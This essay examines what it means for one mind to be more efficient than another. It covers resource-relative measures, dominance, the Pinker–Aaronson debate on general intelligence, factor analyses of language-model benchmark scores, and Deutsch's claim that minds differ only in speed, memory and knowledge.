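# Whether one mind can be far more efficient than another

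## What it means for one mind to be more efficient than another

A mind's efficiency is how much it achieves for each unit of a resource it uses up. The idea comes from engineering and economics, where people compare engines by the work they get from a litre of fuel and factories by the goods they produce per hour of labour. It applies to people, animals and computer programs, and it differs from ability. If two students can both solve a problem, but one takes an hour and the other takes a week, they are equally able to solve it but the first is more efficient. AI researchers, economists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how large differences in efficiency could become, mostly because of what they would imply about machines that design other machines.

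The claim that one mind is more efficient than another is incomplete until someone specifies the resource being used. Five resources matter in these arguments: time, computation, energy, experience and money. Computation is the amount of calculation a mind carries out, which computer scientists usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Energy is measured in joules or kilowatt-hours. Experience is the number of examples, games, words or attempts a learner needs to reach a given skill, and a learner that needs few has high sample efficiency. Money is the total cost at market prices. A mind can use little of one resource and a lot of another. For example, a program that masters a board game in an afternoon may have played more games in that time than a person could play in several lifetimes, so it learns quickly but has low sample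 efficiency.

Writers on advanced AI also use "efficient" in another sense. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict. An agent could meet that standard even if it consumed the output of a power station. From here on, efficiency means only achievement per unit of resource.

### Orders and ratios

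An ordinal scale gives an order but no meaningful ratios. The runner who came fourth in a race was slower than the runner who came second, but not necessarily twice as slow. A ratio scale, such as hours, joules or dollars, has a true zero, so "ten times as much" has a meaning. Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength in chess, fall in between. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that a fixed gap in Elo corresponds in theory to the same probability of winning anywhere on the scale. But the zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change the prediction for any game, but a player at 2,800 would go from having twice the rating of a player at 1,400 to having about 1.6 times as much.

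The distinction matters for claims about machines, some of which the philosopher David Thorstad collects in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set as their minimum target a general intelligence 100 to 1,000 times the human level, which makes sense only on a ratio scale. David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This comparison requires less, but the sizes of the two gaps must still be meaningful. Claims about growth also depend on the scale. Thorstad explains that a rise from 1 to 2 units of intelligence equals a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms, but a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms. On an ordinal scale neither comparison means anything, because we could relabel the levels 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 50 without losing any information.

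This problem does not affect efficiency at a single task with a single resource, because hours and joules have true zeros. The difficulty begins when several tasks have to be added together.

### Three minds and two tasks

Suppose three minds, A, B and C, do two kinds of job: translating a letter and finding the fault in a broken circuit. All three do each job equally well, and time is the only resource that counts.

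| Mind | Translating one letter | Finding one circuit fault |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| B | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| C | 1 hour | 3 hours |

An office that receives three letters for every broken circuit would prefer A to B, since A needs 16 hours for that batch and B needs 22. A repair shop that receives one letter for every three circuits would prefer B, which needs 18 hours to A's 32. The ranking flips at three letters to two circuits, where each needs 26 hours. Which is more efficient overall therefore depends on the mix of work, which isn't a property of A or B.

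C needs 6 hours for the office's batch and 10 for the shop's. C would finish any mix of these jobs first, because it is quicker at each one. Decision theorists call this dominance. One mind dominates another when it is at least as good on every task for every resource, and better on at least one.

Dominance establishes which mind is more efficient, but not by a single number. C is twice as efficient as A at letters and 3.3 times as efficient at circuits, and for mixed work the figure falls somewhere between (about 2.7 for the office). Whatever the mix, C is at least twice as efficient as A. Similarly, someone who holds that a machine could be a thousand times as efficient as a person could mean that it would be at least a thousand times as efficient at every task. That is a very strong claim, but it doesn't require agreement about how to weight the tasks.

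Dominance is also easy to lose. If C used ten times as much electricity as A on each job, C would no longer dominate A, and ranking them would require deciding how many kilowatt-hours an hour is worth. If the comparison covered thousands of tasks instead of two, C would fail to dominate A if A did better at even one of them.

### Optimisation divided by resources

Much of the interest in such comparisons goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, or 1966 in some bibliographies). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The pace of any such process would depend on how much design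 work each mind got out of a limited stock of chips, electricity and time. If a new design needs half the computation for the same thinking, the same hardware can do twice as much of it. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) includes resources in its description of intelligence, which is optimisation power, the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in one's preferences, divided by the resources used.

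Yudkowsky develops the idea through examples. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had optimisation power because it could steer a chessboard towards winning positions, but it could do nothing else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, whereas a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also works across many domains and produces impressive designs, but Yudkowsky argues that it uses resources far less efficiently than engineers do. Human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments, he says, would produce things far superior to anything in biology. He therefore defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", because evolution would count as a great intellect if the definition ignored resources.

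Yudkowsky's earlier post *Measuring Optimization Power* measures optimisation by counting the possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one the agent achieved. If there are *N* possible outcomes and *n* of them are at least that good, the optimisation power in bits is log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*n*). Hitting a target that covers one outcome in 1,024 takes 10 bits, and each halving of the target adds one more.

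Bits have a true zero, the score of an agent that ends up with the worst possible outcome, so dividing them by FLOP gives a ratio. But the ratio can mislead, and Yudkowsky himself calls the division "very naive". In his example, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, so their ratios are equal. Yet a blind guesser would need about a trillion times as many tries to hit the 80-bit target as the 40-bit one, while the second mind used only twice as much computation as the first. Yudkowsky suspects that the second mind is better designed. A reader of the post added that the figures don't show how either mind would do with the other's resources, since one might make good use of extra computation while the other could not. A fair comparison would therefore hold the resources equal, or trace how each mind's results change as its resources grow.

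Another reader, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Toby, objected to using bits as the measure. Take a program whose task is to output ten million bits, all of them the same. Only two of the 2<sup>10,000,000</sup> possible outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code achieve it. A program that outputs a pleasant song as a music file of the same length scores lower, because many more files would qualify, though most people would call the song much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the repeated bits look easy only to a mind that already sees the pattern, and that a searcher limited to trying random strings would find them harder than the song. He is correct, but his answer implies that bits measure how rare a solution is rather than how much work a particular mind must do to find it.

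The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection to the division. He proposed a production function, a formula that gives the output on a given job for given amounts of each input, and so shows how much one more unit of an input would add. Yudkowsky replied that this still divides output by input, and that economists can combine different inputs only by using prices. Market prices depend on the judgments of traders, who may value things badly, and a more powerful system might value the same resources quite differently. He conceded that he might have to settle for "a partial ordering among intelligences", based on better performance with the same resources. Dominance produces this kind of ordering, which ranks C above A and B but leaves A and B unranked. By 2013 Yudkowsky also suspected that the definition might not suit the debate about self-improvement at all, because the narrowness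 of a target corresponds poorly to most of what we can observe in history.

### Hardware and method

A gain in efficiency can come from the machinery or from the method that runs on it. Finding one name in an alphabetical list of a million by reading from the top takes about 500,000 looks on average. Opening the list in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating the step takes at most 20. Even on a computer a thousand times slower, the halving method finishes about 25 times sooner. A faster chip saves time and a chip that draws less power per operation saves energy, but neither reduces the amount of computation. The better method does, and it usually saves time, energy and money as well. Its advantage also grows with the list, because doubling the length doubles the reading but adds only one look to the halving method.

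A mind's efficiency depends on more than the speed of its parts. Irving John Good, in a passage from organism.earth's collection of his quotes, expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many operations going on at once. Yudkowsky reports that exponentially more computing power gives an unchanged chess program only linear gains in Elo, and that chess algorithms had lately improved much faster than the hardware they ran on.

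### Three separate questions

People who disagree about superhuman machines may disagree about whether minds in general have a scale of efficiency at all, a question the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson have debated. Or they may accept a scale but disagree about how far it extends above humans, or whether a system can move up it by its own work. These questions can have different answers. In chess, there is a scale and programs are far above the best human players on it, but a program that only plays chess does not write better chess programs. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. He also notes that the case for an intelligence explosion might be restated without the notion of general intelligence. That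 seems right, since a machine that was efficient at programming and chip design but mediocre at everything else might be enough for the argument.

The phrase "its own work" is also hard to pin down. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that what counts as the "self" in self-improvement depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. So does a case that Hanson put to Yudkowsky in 2008, in an exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart led a team that built tools for building better tools, and in 1968 it showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and by Hanson's account its inventions had not made it radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation is that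 tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a system's output becomes an input to the system itself. Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains, whereas an AI could in principle rewrite the methods by which it thinks, though it might still need the thousands of small insights.

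## Pinker and Aaronson on whether general intelligence has a scale

In June 2022 a handful of psychologists, computer scientists and writers were arguing by email about whether larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would end up doing all the intellectual work that people do. Steven Pinker wrote an essay setting out his doubts. Aaronson (2022) published it on his blog in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, with his own response and a reply from Pinker, and the two resumed the argument there a month later. They agreed about most of GPT-3's strengths and failings, but Aaronson thought their real disagreement was over whether general intelligence is a coherent concept.

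### Pinker's argument

Across the two exchanges, Pinker argues roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
2. Goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent in themselves, and a strategy that is clever for one goal may be stupid for another. A basketball tactic can be smart for a team that wants to win and stupid for a team that wants to lose.
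3. No physical system knows everything about its world, so no single method attains every goal. There are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.
4. Psychologists do measure something they call general intelligence, or *g*, but it only describes how people differ from one another. It doesn't explain how anyone thinks, and it says nothing about minds outside the human range.
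5. "Superintelligence" is therefore like "superpower". Anyone can list what Superman does, but there is no single thing that he has a lot of.

Andrew Gauthier, a reader of Aaronson's blog, objected to inferring many intelligences from many goals. He argued that a tactic that works under professional rules may fail under college rules, but the same player can learn to play under both, and can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher. He therefore attributed general intelligence to the system that comes up with the strategies, not to any one strategy.

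Aaronson was willing to concede more. He supposed that every AI system has a narrow goal, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis or making a hit romantic comedy, but that for any such goal a system would outperform the best humans. This is dominance, and it doesn't require an overall score, because even if there are a million intelligences, one mind can be ahead of another in all of them. It would not matter much to the humans whether one program or a million outperformed them. Aaronson did not show that this could happen, but the supposition makes sense even if Pinker is right that intelligence is always relative to a goal.

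In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. From these correlations we can calculate *g*, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as a single number can. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation.

Pinker defends *g* as a measure of individual differences. He compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful variable but doesn't explain how cars move. In the second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson relayed a question from another blogger, Sarah Constantin, who asked why *g*, if it measures something real in people, shouldn't still make sense well beyond the human maximum. Pinker answered that *g* exists as a variable only because test scores rise and fall together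 in humans. In the 1970s a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person, and old-fashioned programs also beat people at vocabulary and analogy tests. He said that if superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, it would have existed for decades without helping anyone cure cancer.

Pinker seems to be right about this. IQ scores are relative to a population, with the average set at 100, so if everyone's memory and reasoning improved equally overnight, the average would still be 100. A score of 200 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100. It also isn't clear that *g* has a single cause. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity from *g* as a capacity in the brain that produces the regularity, and notes that Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative in 1916. If each test draws on a large sample of small mental processes, and the samples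 overlap, scores will correlate even without a common capacity. These points remove one argument for a scale, but they don't show that there is none.

Besides comparing superintelligence to superpowers, Pinker had likened it to a perpetual motion machine and a square circle. Aaronson replied that a square circle is incoherent, whereas we would recognise a perpetual motion machine if we saw one, even though physics rules it out. He argued that if superintelligence is coherent but impossible to build, someone has to say what prevents it. He saw no reason to think the human brain was near the physical limit, because the width of the birth canal and a limited energy supply had constrained it, and evolution had not selected it for algebraic number theory.

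Pinker answered that superintelligence corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world. Machines fly, lift weights and detect X-rays, but each uses a different technology. Aaronson then imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for writing letters, playing music, doing accounts and talking to friends, and objects that no single "superpower" could enable all of those. The sceptic would have been wrong, because one mechanism underlies them all. Whether thinking resembles computing in this respect, or resembles Superman's assortment of powers, depends on how minds work, and the definition of intelligence in Pinker's first premise doesn't settle it.

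### Einstein a thousand times faster

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence. He offered an example of something that almost anyone would call superintelligent, a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. If it started with the physics of 1904, it would reach special relativity in a few hours. It would reach general relativity, which took the historical Einstein another ten years, less than four days later. In a year it would have the thoughts that Einstein at his peak would have had in a thousand years. If nothing else worked, engineers could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. This assumes the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a kind of computation, so a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would think. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Srinivasa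 Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all able to work with thousands of their own copies.

The example gives "a thousand times as efficient" an exact meaning. The fast Einstein does everything the slow one does in a thousandth of the time, so for purely mental work the ratio is a thousand however we weight the tasks. But this ratio measures only time. The simulation might use far more energy than a brain, and then the fast Einstein would not be more efficient than the original in every respect.

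The first of Pinker's three replies was that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein resisted quantum mechanics and thought that only a world government could save humanity, and Pinker argued that a machine which produced such opinions in seconds would not obviously be superintelligent. Mateus Araújo, a reader of the blog, replied that a machine which produced relativity in a few hours would be impressive enough, whatever its political opinions. That is fair, though Pinker's reply does show that making a mind faster does not otherwise improve it.

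Pinker also argued that speed is of limited use in science because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit needed to write down a theory doubles the number of candidates, a thousandfold faster search reaches theories only about ten bits longer, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. He concluded that progress depends on looking in the right small corner of the space, which takes quality of thought as well as speed. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for finding the right corner and the speed-up comes on top of it. Aaronson is right about the discoveries Einstein actually made, which would come a thousand times sooner. How much more the machine would discover afterwards depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder, which we can't learn from the example. Aaronson granted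 that a thousand years might yield little more than the historical Einstein produced, but he considered this a radical view and not a sensible default.

Pinker's last reply was that particle accelerator experiments and clinical trials take time however fast scientists think, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Araújo answered that theory sometimes lags far behind the evidence. He said the physics behind special relativity was known by 1862, so a fast enough thinker might have found the theory 43 years early. But even if Araújo is right about relativity, few people would expect faster thinking to give similarly early results for a drug whose effects take years to appear.

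Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had taken part in the original emails, raised a different objection in the comments. He imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution. If sped up a thousandfold, this man would presumably write thousands of mediocre papers and make no breakthroughs. Yet Einstein was not a thousand times more intelligent than him, and may not have scored higher on a measure like IQ. Davis inferred that speed has little to do with genius, and that we cannot be confident how much more a faster Einstein would have achieved.

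Aaronson replied that he had never meant to rely on a lone genius, and described a whole community of fast thinkers producing prize-winning novels and publishable computer science at the click of a button. Davis still disagreed. He wrote that a great novel comes from a lifetime of experience, so a faster Austen would have finished *Pride and Prejudice* in minutes but would not necessarily have gone on to write *Emma*, let alone *Middlemarch*. He also asked "So what?" about playing all of human history at a thousand times its speed, since events would simply happen a thousand times as fast.

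Davis's mediocre scientist shows that two minds can differ in which results they ever reach, as well as in how long they take, so a scale of intelligence cannot measure speed alone. (The physicist David Deutsch would say that any difference in the results they reach comes down to speed, memory and knowledge.) But the remark about history seems to imply that speed alone can make a large difference to efficiency. If everyone speeds up together, nothing changes from the inside, but if one community gets through a millennium of thought while its neighbours get through a year, the difference is very large, even if no member of the faster community is any cleverer than before.

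### Many dimensions and trade-offs

Other writers have gone further than Pinker and argued that no mind could be ahead of humans in every respect. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) compares the usual picture of intelligence to a scale of loudness, with small animals at the quiet end and geniuses at the loud end. He proposes a space of many dimensions instead. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

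This doesn't follow, since one mind could be ahead on every dimension. Kelly's second argument would rule that out. He says engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialists, as a Swiss army knife loses to a proper saw. He notes that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a class beat humans at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average human at everything. This is a claim about engineering, which evidence could overturn. His example also partly works against him, because an employer with access to the whole class of machines doesn't need one that does everything, only a way to send each job to the right machine.

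The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby gives a reason to expect such trade-offs. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) argues that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. Brains and computers are tiny compared with the world they deal with, so they rely on shortcuts that discard nearly all the information, and a shortcut that works in one domain misleads in another. (The no-free-lunch theorem is a related result about learning methods averaged over all possible problems.) But Tooby adds that a mind can become competent at more and more things by bundling many specialised programs and learning when to use each, though its blind spots never vanish entirely. So the iron law limits single programs much more than minds composed of many. A larger bundle would presumably need more memory, more energy and more time to choose between programs.

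Humans look like a bundle of this kind. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares people with peregrine falcons, which dive at 240 miles per hour, and sperm whales, which dive miles below the surface. Neither animal could survive in the other's environment, but humans have flown faster than falcons and gone deeper than whales in vehicles they designed, though nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for either task. The comparison overstates what an individual person can do, since submarines and aircraft took large organisations and centuries of accumulated knowledge, but falcons have achieved nothing comparable even as a species.

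The same page has an example from software that counts against a strict trade-off. A variant of the algorithm that first mastered Go broke records in chess and did well at Atari video games, whereas Deep Blue, an older chess program, could not even play checkers. The more general method was also better at chess than the specialised programs. Each trained copy could play only the game it was trained on, so only the learning method was general.

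The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend the many-dimensions view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence much as Pinker does and add that it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They imagine someone measuring this by listing every type of task, weighting the types and adding up the scores. One version might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another equally plausible version would give a very different number, and there is no neutral way to choose between them. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, a pattern they call "strange intelligence".

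Pinker and Aaronson are probably right that no precise number is defensible. But they also accept that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure, which allows more ranking than their conclusion might suggest. If every reasonable weighting puts one mind above another, we can rank the two without choosing a weighting. In the case of A and B, who translated letters and mended circuits, A does not dominate B, but anyone sure that letters will always outnumber circuits by more than three to two would count A as more efficient. A scale can also be vague in the middle and clear at the ends, as "bald" is. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that there is no formal theory of generality, yet humans are clearly more general than fruit flies. Neither point helps us rank two minds that have different strengths and are close overall.

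### One factor in the scores of AI models

As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, how much a single number would leave out depends on how strongly different abilities correlate. We can check this for language models because developers test each model on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. Researchers can treat the models as people and the benchmarks as IQ subtests, and look for a counterpart of *g*. The usual method puts all the scores on the same scale, calculates the correlations between tests, and finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first factor, that accounts for the most variation between models. The first factor would account for 20% of the variance if five tests were completely uncorrelated, and 100% if they were perfectly correlated.

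An early study by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and described their abilities with three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Most later work has found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023, revised 2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten widely cited benchmarks, and Krakauer used a small group of well-known models with complete scores.

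| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance in the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all models | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, trend over time removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, models from September 2024 on | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The research institute Epoch AI found a smaller share. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers benchmarks created since 2023, the first factor holds about half the variance. All these figures equal or exceed the typical human range, but the comparison is loose. Newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything, which makes any two tests correlate, and samples of people don't usually include such a trend. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warns that a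 wide spread of release dates inflates such figures. Krakauer dealt with this by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysing only how far each model stood above or below it. The first factor still held 77% of the variance, down from 90%. The 64% for the newest models might mean that they have begun to specialise, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to tell.

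The same studies contain some signs of the trade-offs that Tooby predicts. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor but finds a negative link, which this factor does not explain, between a test of common sense and a test of resistance to popular falsehoods. Krakauer subtracted the general factor from his five tests and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. That average mostly follows from the arithmetic of the subtraction, so it is weak evidence that models trade one skill for another. When five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, as they do here, removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to nearly zero, and their average correlation must then be about −0.25. The positive correlations that remain are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates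 with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlates with writing code.

The general factor's existence is more certain than its cause. It may partly reflect which tests people choose, and model size may also contribute. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in one large collection of scores is mostly a proxy for model size. When Kearns built a statistical model that treats size separately from ability, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. If that is correct, the factor is a poor guide to efficiency, because bigger models generally need more computation for every answer, and a high score may reflect that extra computation rather than better use of it.

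Epoch AI describes two further possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world because a second, borderline factor separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. These models were unusually good at operating computers and writing software, which Anthropic had concentrated on, but unexceptional at advanced mathematics. A contingent world would fit Pinker's explanation of *g*, in which a car with a powerful engine is likely to have a good sound system too. Buyers of expensive cars want both, but tuning the engine doesn't improve the sound system.

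### Why a common factor gives no ratios

Even a perfect general factor would not show that one model is ten times as intelligent as another. Krakauer reports his factor on a scale where the weakest model in the sample, Llama 2 70B Chat, scores 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, scores 100. GPT-4 scores 58 and its successor GPT-4o scores 86. If he had included a weaker model, the zero would have moved and every ratio between scores would have changed.

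The same is true of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that model *m* scores

σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

on benchmark *b*, where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values that best fit the known scores.

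The formula uses only the gap between C and D, so its predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every α. Ho and colleagues must therefore choose a zero and a unit by convention, and they use the difficulty and steepness of a benchmark called WinoGrande. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, about 1.7 times as much. If we added 10 to everything, GPT-5 would have only 1.09 times as much. Comparisons of gaps remain valid, as they do for temperatures in Celsius. For example, the model o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on any version of the scale, provided we accept the S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that no single number captures what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity.

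They get closer to a real ratio by relating capability to how long people take on the tasks a model can complete. In their fit, each extra unit of capability multiplies that time by about 40, so GPT-5 should manage tasks that take people roughly 48 times as long as those GPT-4 can manage. Time has a true zero, so this ratio is meaningful. But it compares the lengths of tasks and doesn't mean GPT-5 does the same work 48 times faster or more cheaply.

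Dividing an index score by cost would not produce a measure of efficiency. Suppose one model has a capability of 1 and costs a dollar to run, and another has a capability of 3 and costs two dollars. The second gets more capability per dollar, 1.5 against 1. If we add 10 to both capabilities, which changes no prediction about any test, the first gets more, 11 against 6.5. So even which model looks more efficient depends on where the scale's zero is. We can avoid the problem by choosing a level of performance and comparing how many dollars or FLOP each model needs to reach it, because both have true zeros, though the answer may differ from one level to the next.

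## Deutsch's claim that minds differ only in speed, memory and knowledge

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, argues that a human being could understand anything that any mind can understand, given enough time, memory and teaching. On this view, a person who fails a test that another mind can pass lacks only the time, memory or knowledge for it. If he is right, no machine could ever surpass us in the way we surpass apes, by understanding things we never could. But one mind could still be far more efficient than another.

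### From universal computers to universal explainers

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that could do the work of any other computing machine, given the right program. It needs only a few simple operations, such as reading a symbol, writing one and moving along a tape. To imitate another machine, it stores a description of that machine and carries out the other machine's steps one by one, which is how a modern phone can run games written for a 1980s console. Computer scientists call this property universality. It holds only if the machine has as much time and memory as the program needs.

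Deutsch adds a claim about physics in an abridged essay on the Oxford Martin School's website (2012), where he writes that a general-purpose computer could emulate anything a physical object does, in as much detail as we like. A brain is a physical object, so some program could do everything a brain does. The brain is also a universal computer, since a patient person with enough paper could carry out any program by hand. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch concludes that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence can, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that technology can equalise both.

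The software half of the argument is that people are "universal explainers", who create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch thinks this process can explain anything that can be explained. In *David Deutsch*, an interview from January 2022, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch brought up the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks aliens might comprehend something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't, just as apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics. Deutsch answered that if the aliens owed this to a special part of their brains, that part would still be a computer, and an artificial device that sent the same signals could do its job in a human head. He also said that anyone who calls something impossible has to explain why. Otherwise we could say "perhaps this is beyond us" about any question.

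### Driving licences and apes

Patel replied that 21 to 24% of Americans score at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, which means they can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Two weeks earlier, Patel had argued in an essay that Deutsch's hypothesis cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid.

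Deutsch accepted that severe brain damage can make people unable to do such tasks. But he said that a difference affecting 24% of the population must be a difference in software. His example was Brett Hall, a populariser of his ideas, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. When Deutsch's relatives were forced to migrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone who thinks in terms of pride and fear instead of logic would have to learn much of a culture, as well as a vocabulary, before they could understand quantum computing.

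Patel then cited identical twins who grew up in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that such twins share and that no researcher has controlled for. This is possible, but he couldn't say what the trait was. He also didn't need to resist the evidence so hard, because inherited differences in speed or memory are compatible with the claim that everyone can reach the same explanations, as long as slower people get there eventually. The podcast episode *Computational and Explanatory Universality* criticises Patel's rival theory of hardware and scale and presents the strongest case for Hall's view that universal explainers have equal intellectual capacity. The inference works if capacity means the range of things a person could come to understand, but it doesn't show that people understand them equally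 fast.

Deutsch's remarks about apes create more difficulty for him. He told Patel that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone transferred the program from a human mind into its brain, neuron by neuron. This implies that an ape's brain is already universal hardware, so such hardware is not enough to make a universal explainer. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic summary, derives the claim that all people can solve problems from the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute anything computable. The thesis can't be sufficient for that claim, because the same argument would imply that apes can do physics.

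On this account, the difference between us and apes is a program, and Rees could ask whether some other program is as far beyond ours as ours is beyond theirs. Deutsch can answer that our brains could run that program too. But he says that putting our program in an ape's brain would create a person there, not teach the ape physics. Running an alien's program in a human brain might likewise create an alien there without helping the human understand anything more. Deutsch therefore needs his premise that guessing and criticism can reach every explanation. He told Patel that the claim that all interesting problems are soluble is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong.

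### What universality leaves open

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that Deutsch confuses theoretical universality with actual performance, as if all universal computers were equally capable. He doesn't go that far. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, recorded by the podcaster Joseph Walker, he says that his own computer differs from Turing's machine because it has finite memory and will eventually break down. The objection applies better to anyone who treats these limits as minor. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that how efficiently something can be computed matters to philosophy even after we know that it can be computed.

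Suppose a computer that makes a million comparisons a second has to put a million cards in alphabetical order. One program compares each card with every other card and counts how many come before it, which gives the card's place. This takes about *n*² comparisons for *n* cards, so a million cards take a trillion comparisons, or eleven and a half days. Another program arranges the cards in ordered pairs, merges the pairs into ordered fours, the fours into eights, and so on. Merging two ordered piles takes few comparisons because the program only compares their top cards. Each round takes at most a million comparisons, and 20 rounds are enough because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. The total is about *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n*, or 20 million comparisons, which take 20 seconds.

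Both programs can sort any pile, so they have the same range. Yet the first needs 50,000 times as much computation as the second for this pile, and nearly four million times as much for a hundred million cards. A person following the programs by hand, making one comparison a second for sixteen hours a day, would need just under a year to sort this pile by merging and about 600 lifetimes of 80 years each to sort it by the other method. A large enough difference in computation therefore changes what someone with a finite life can do at all.

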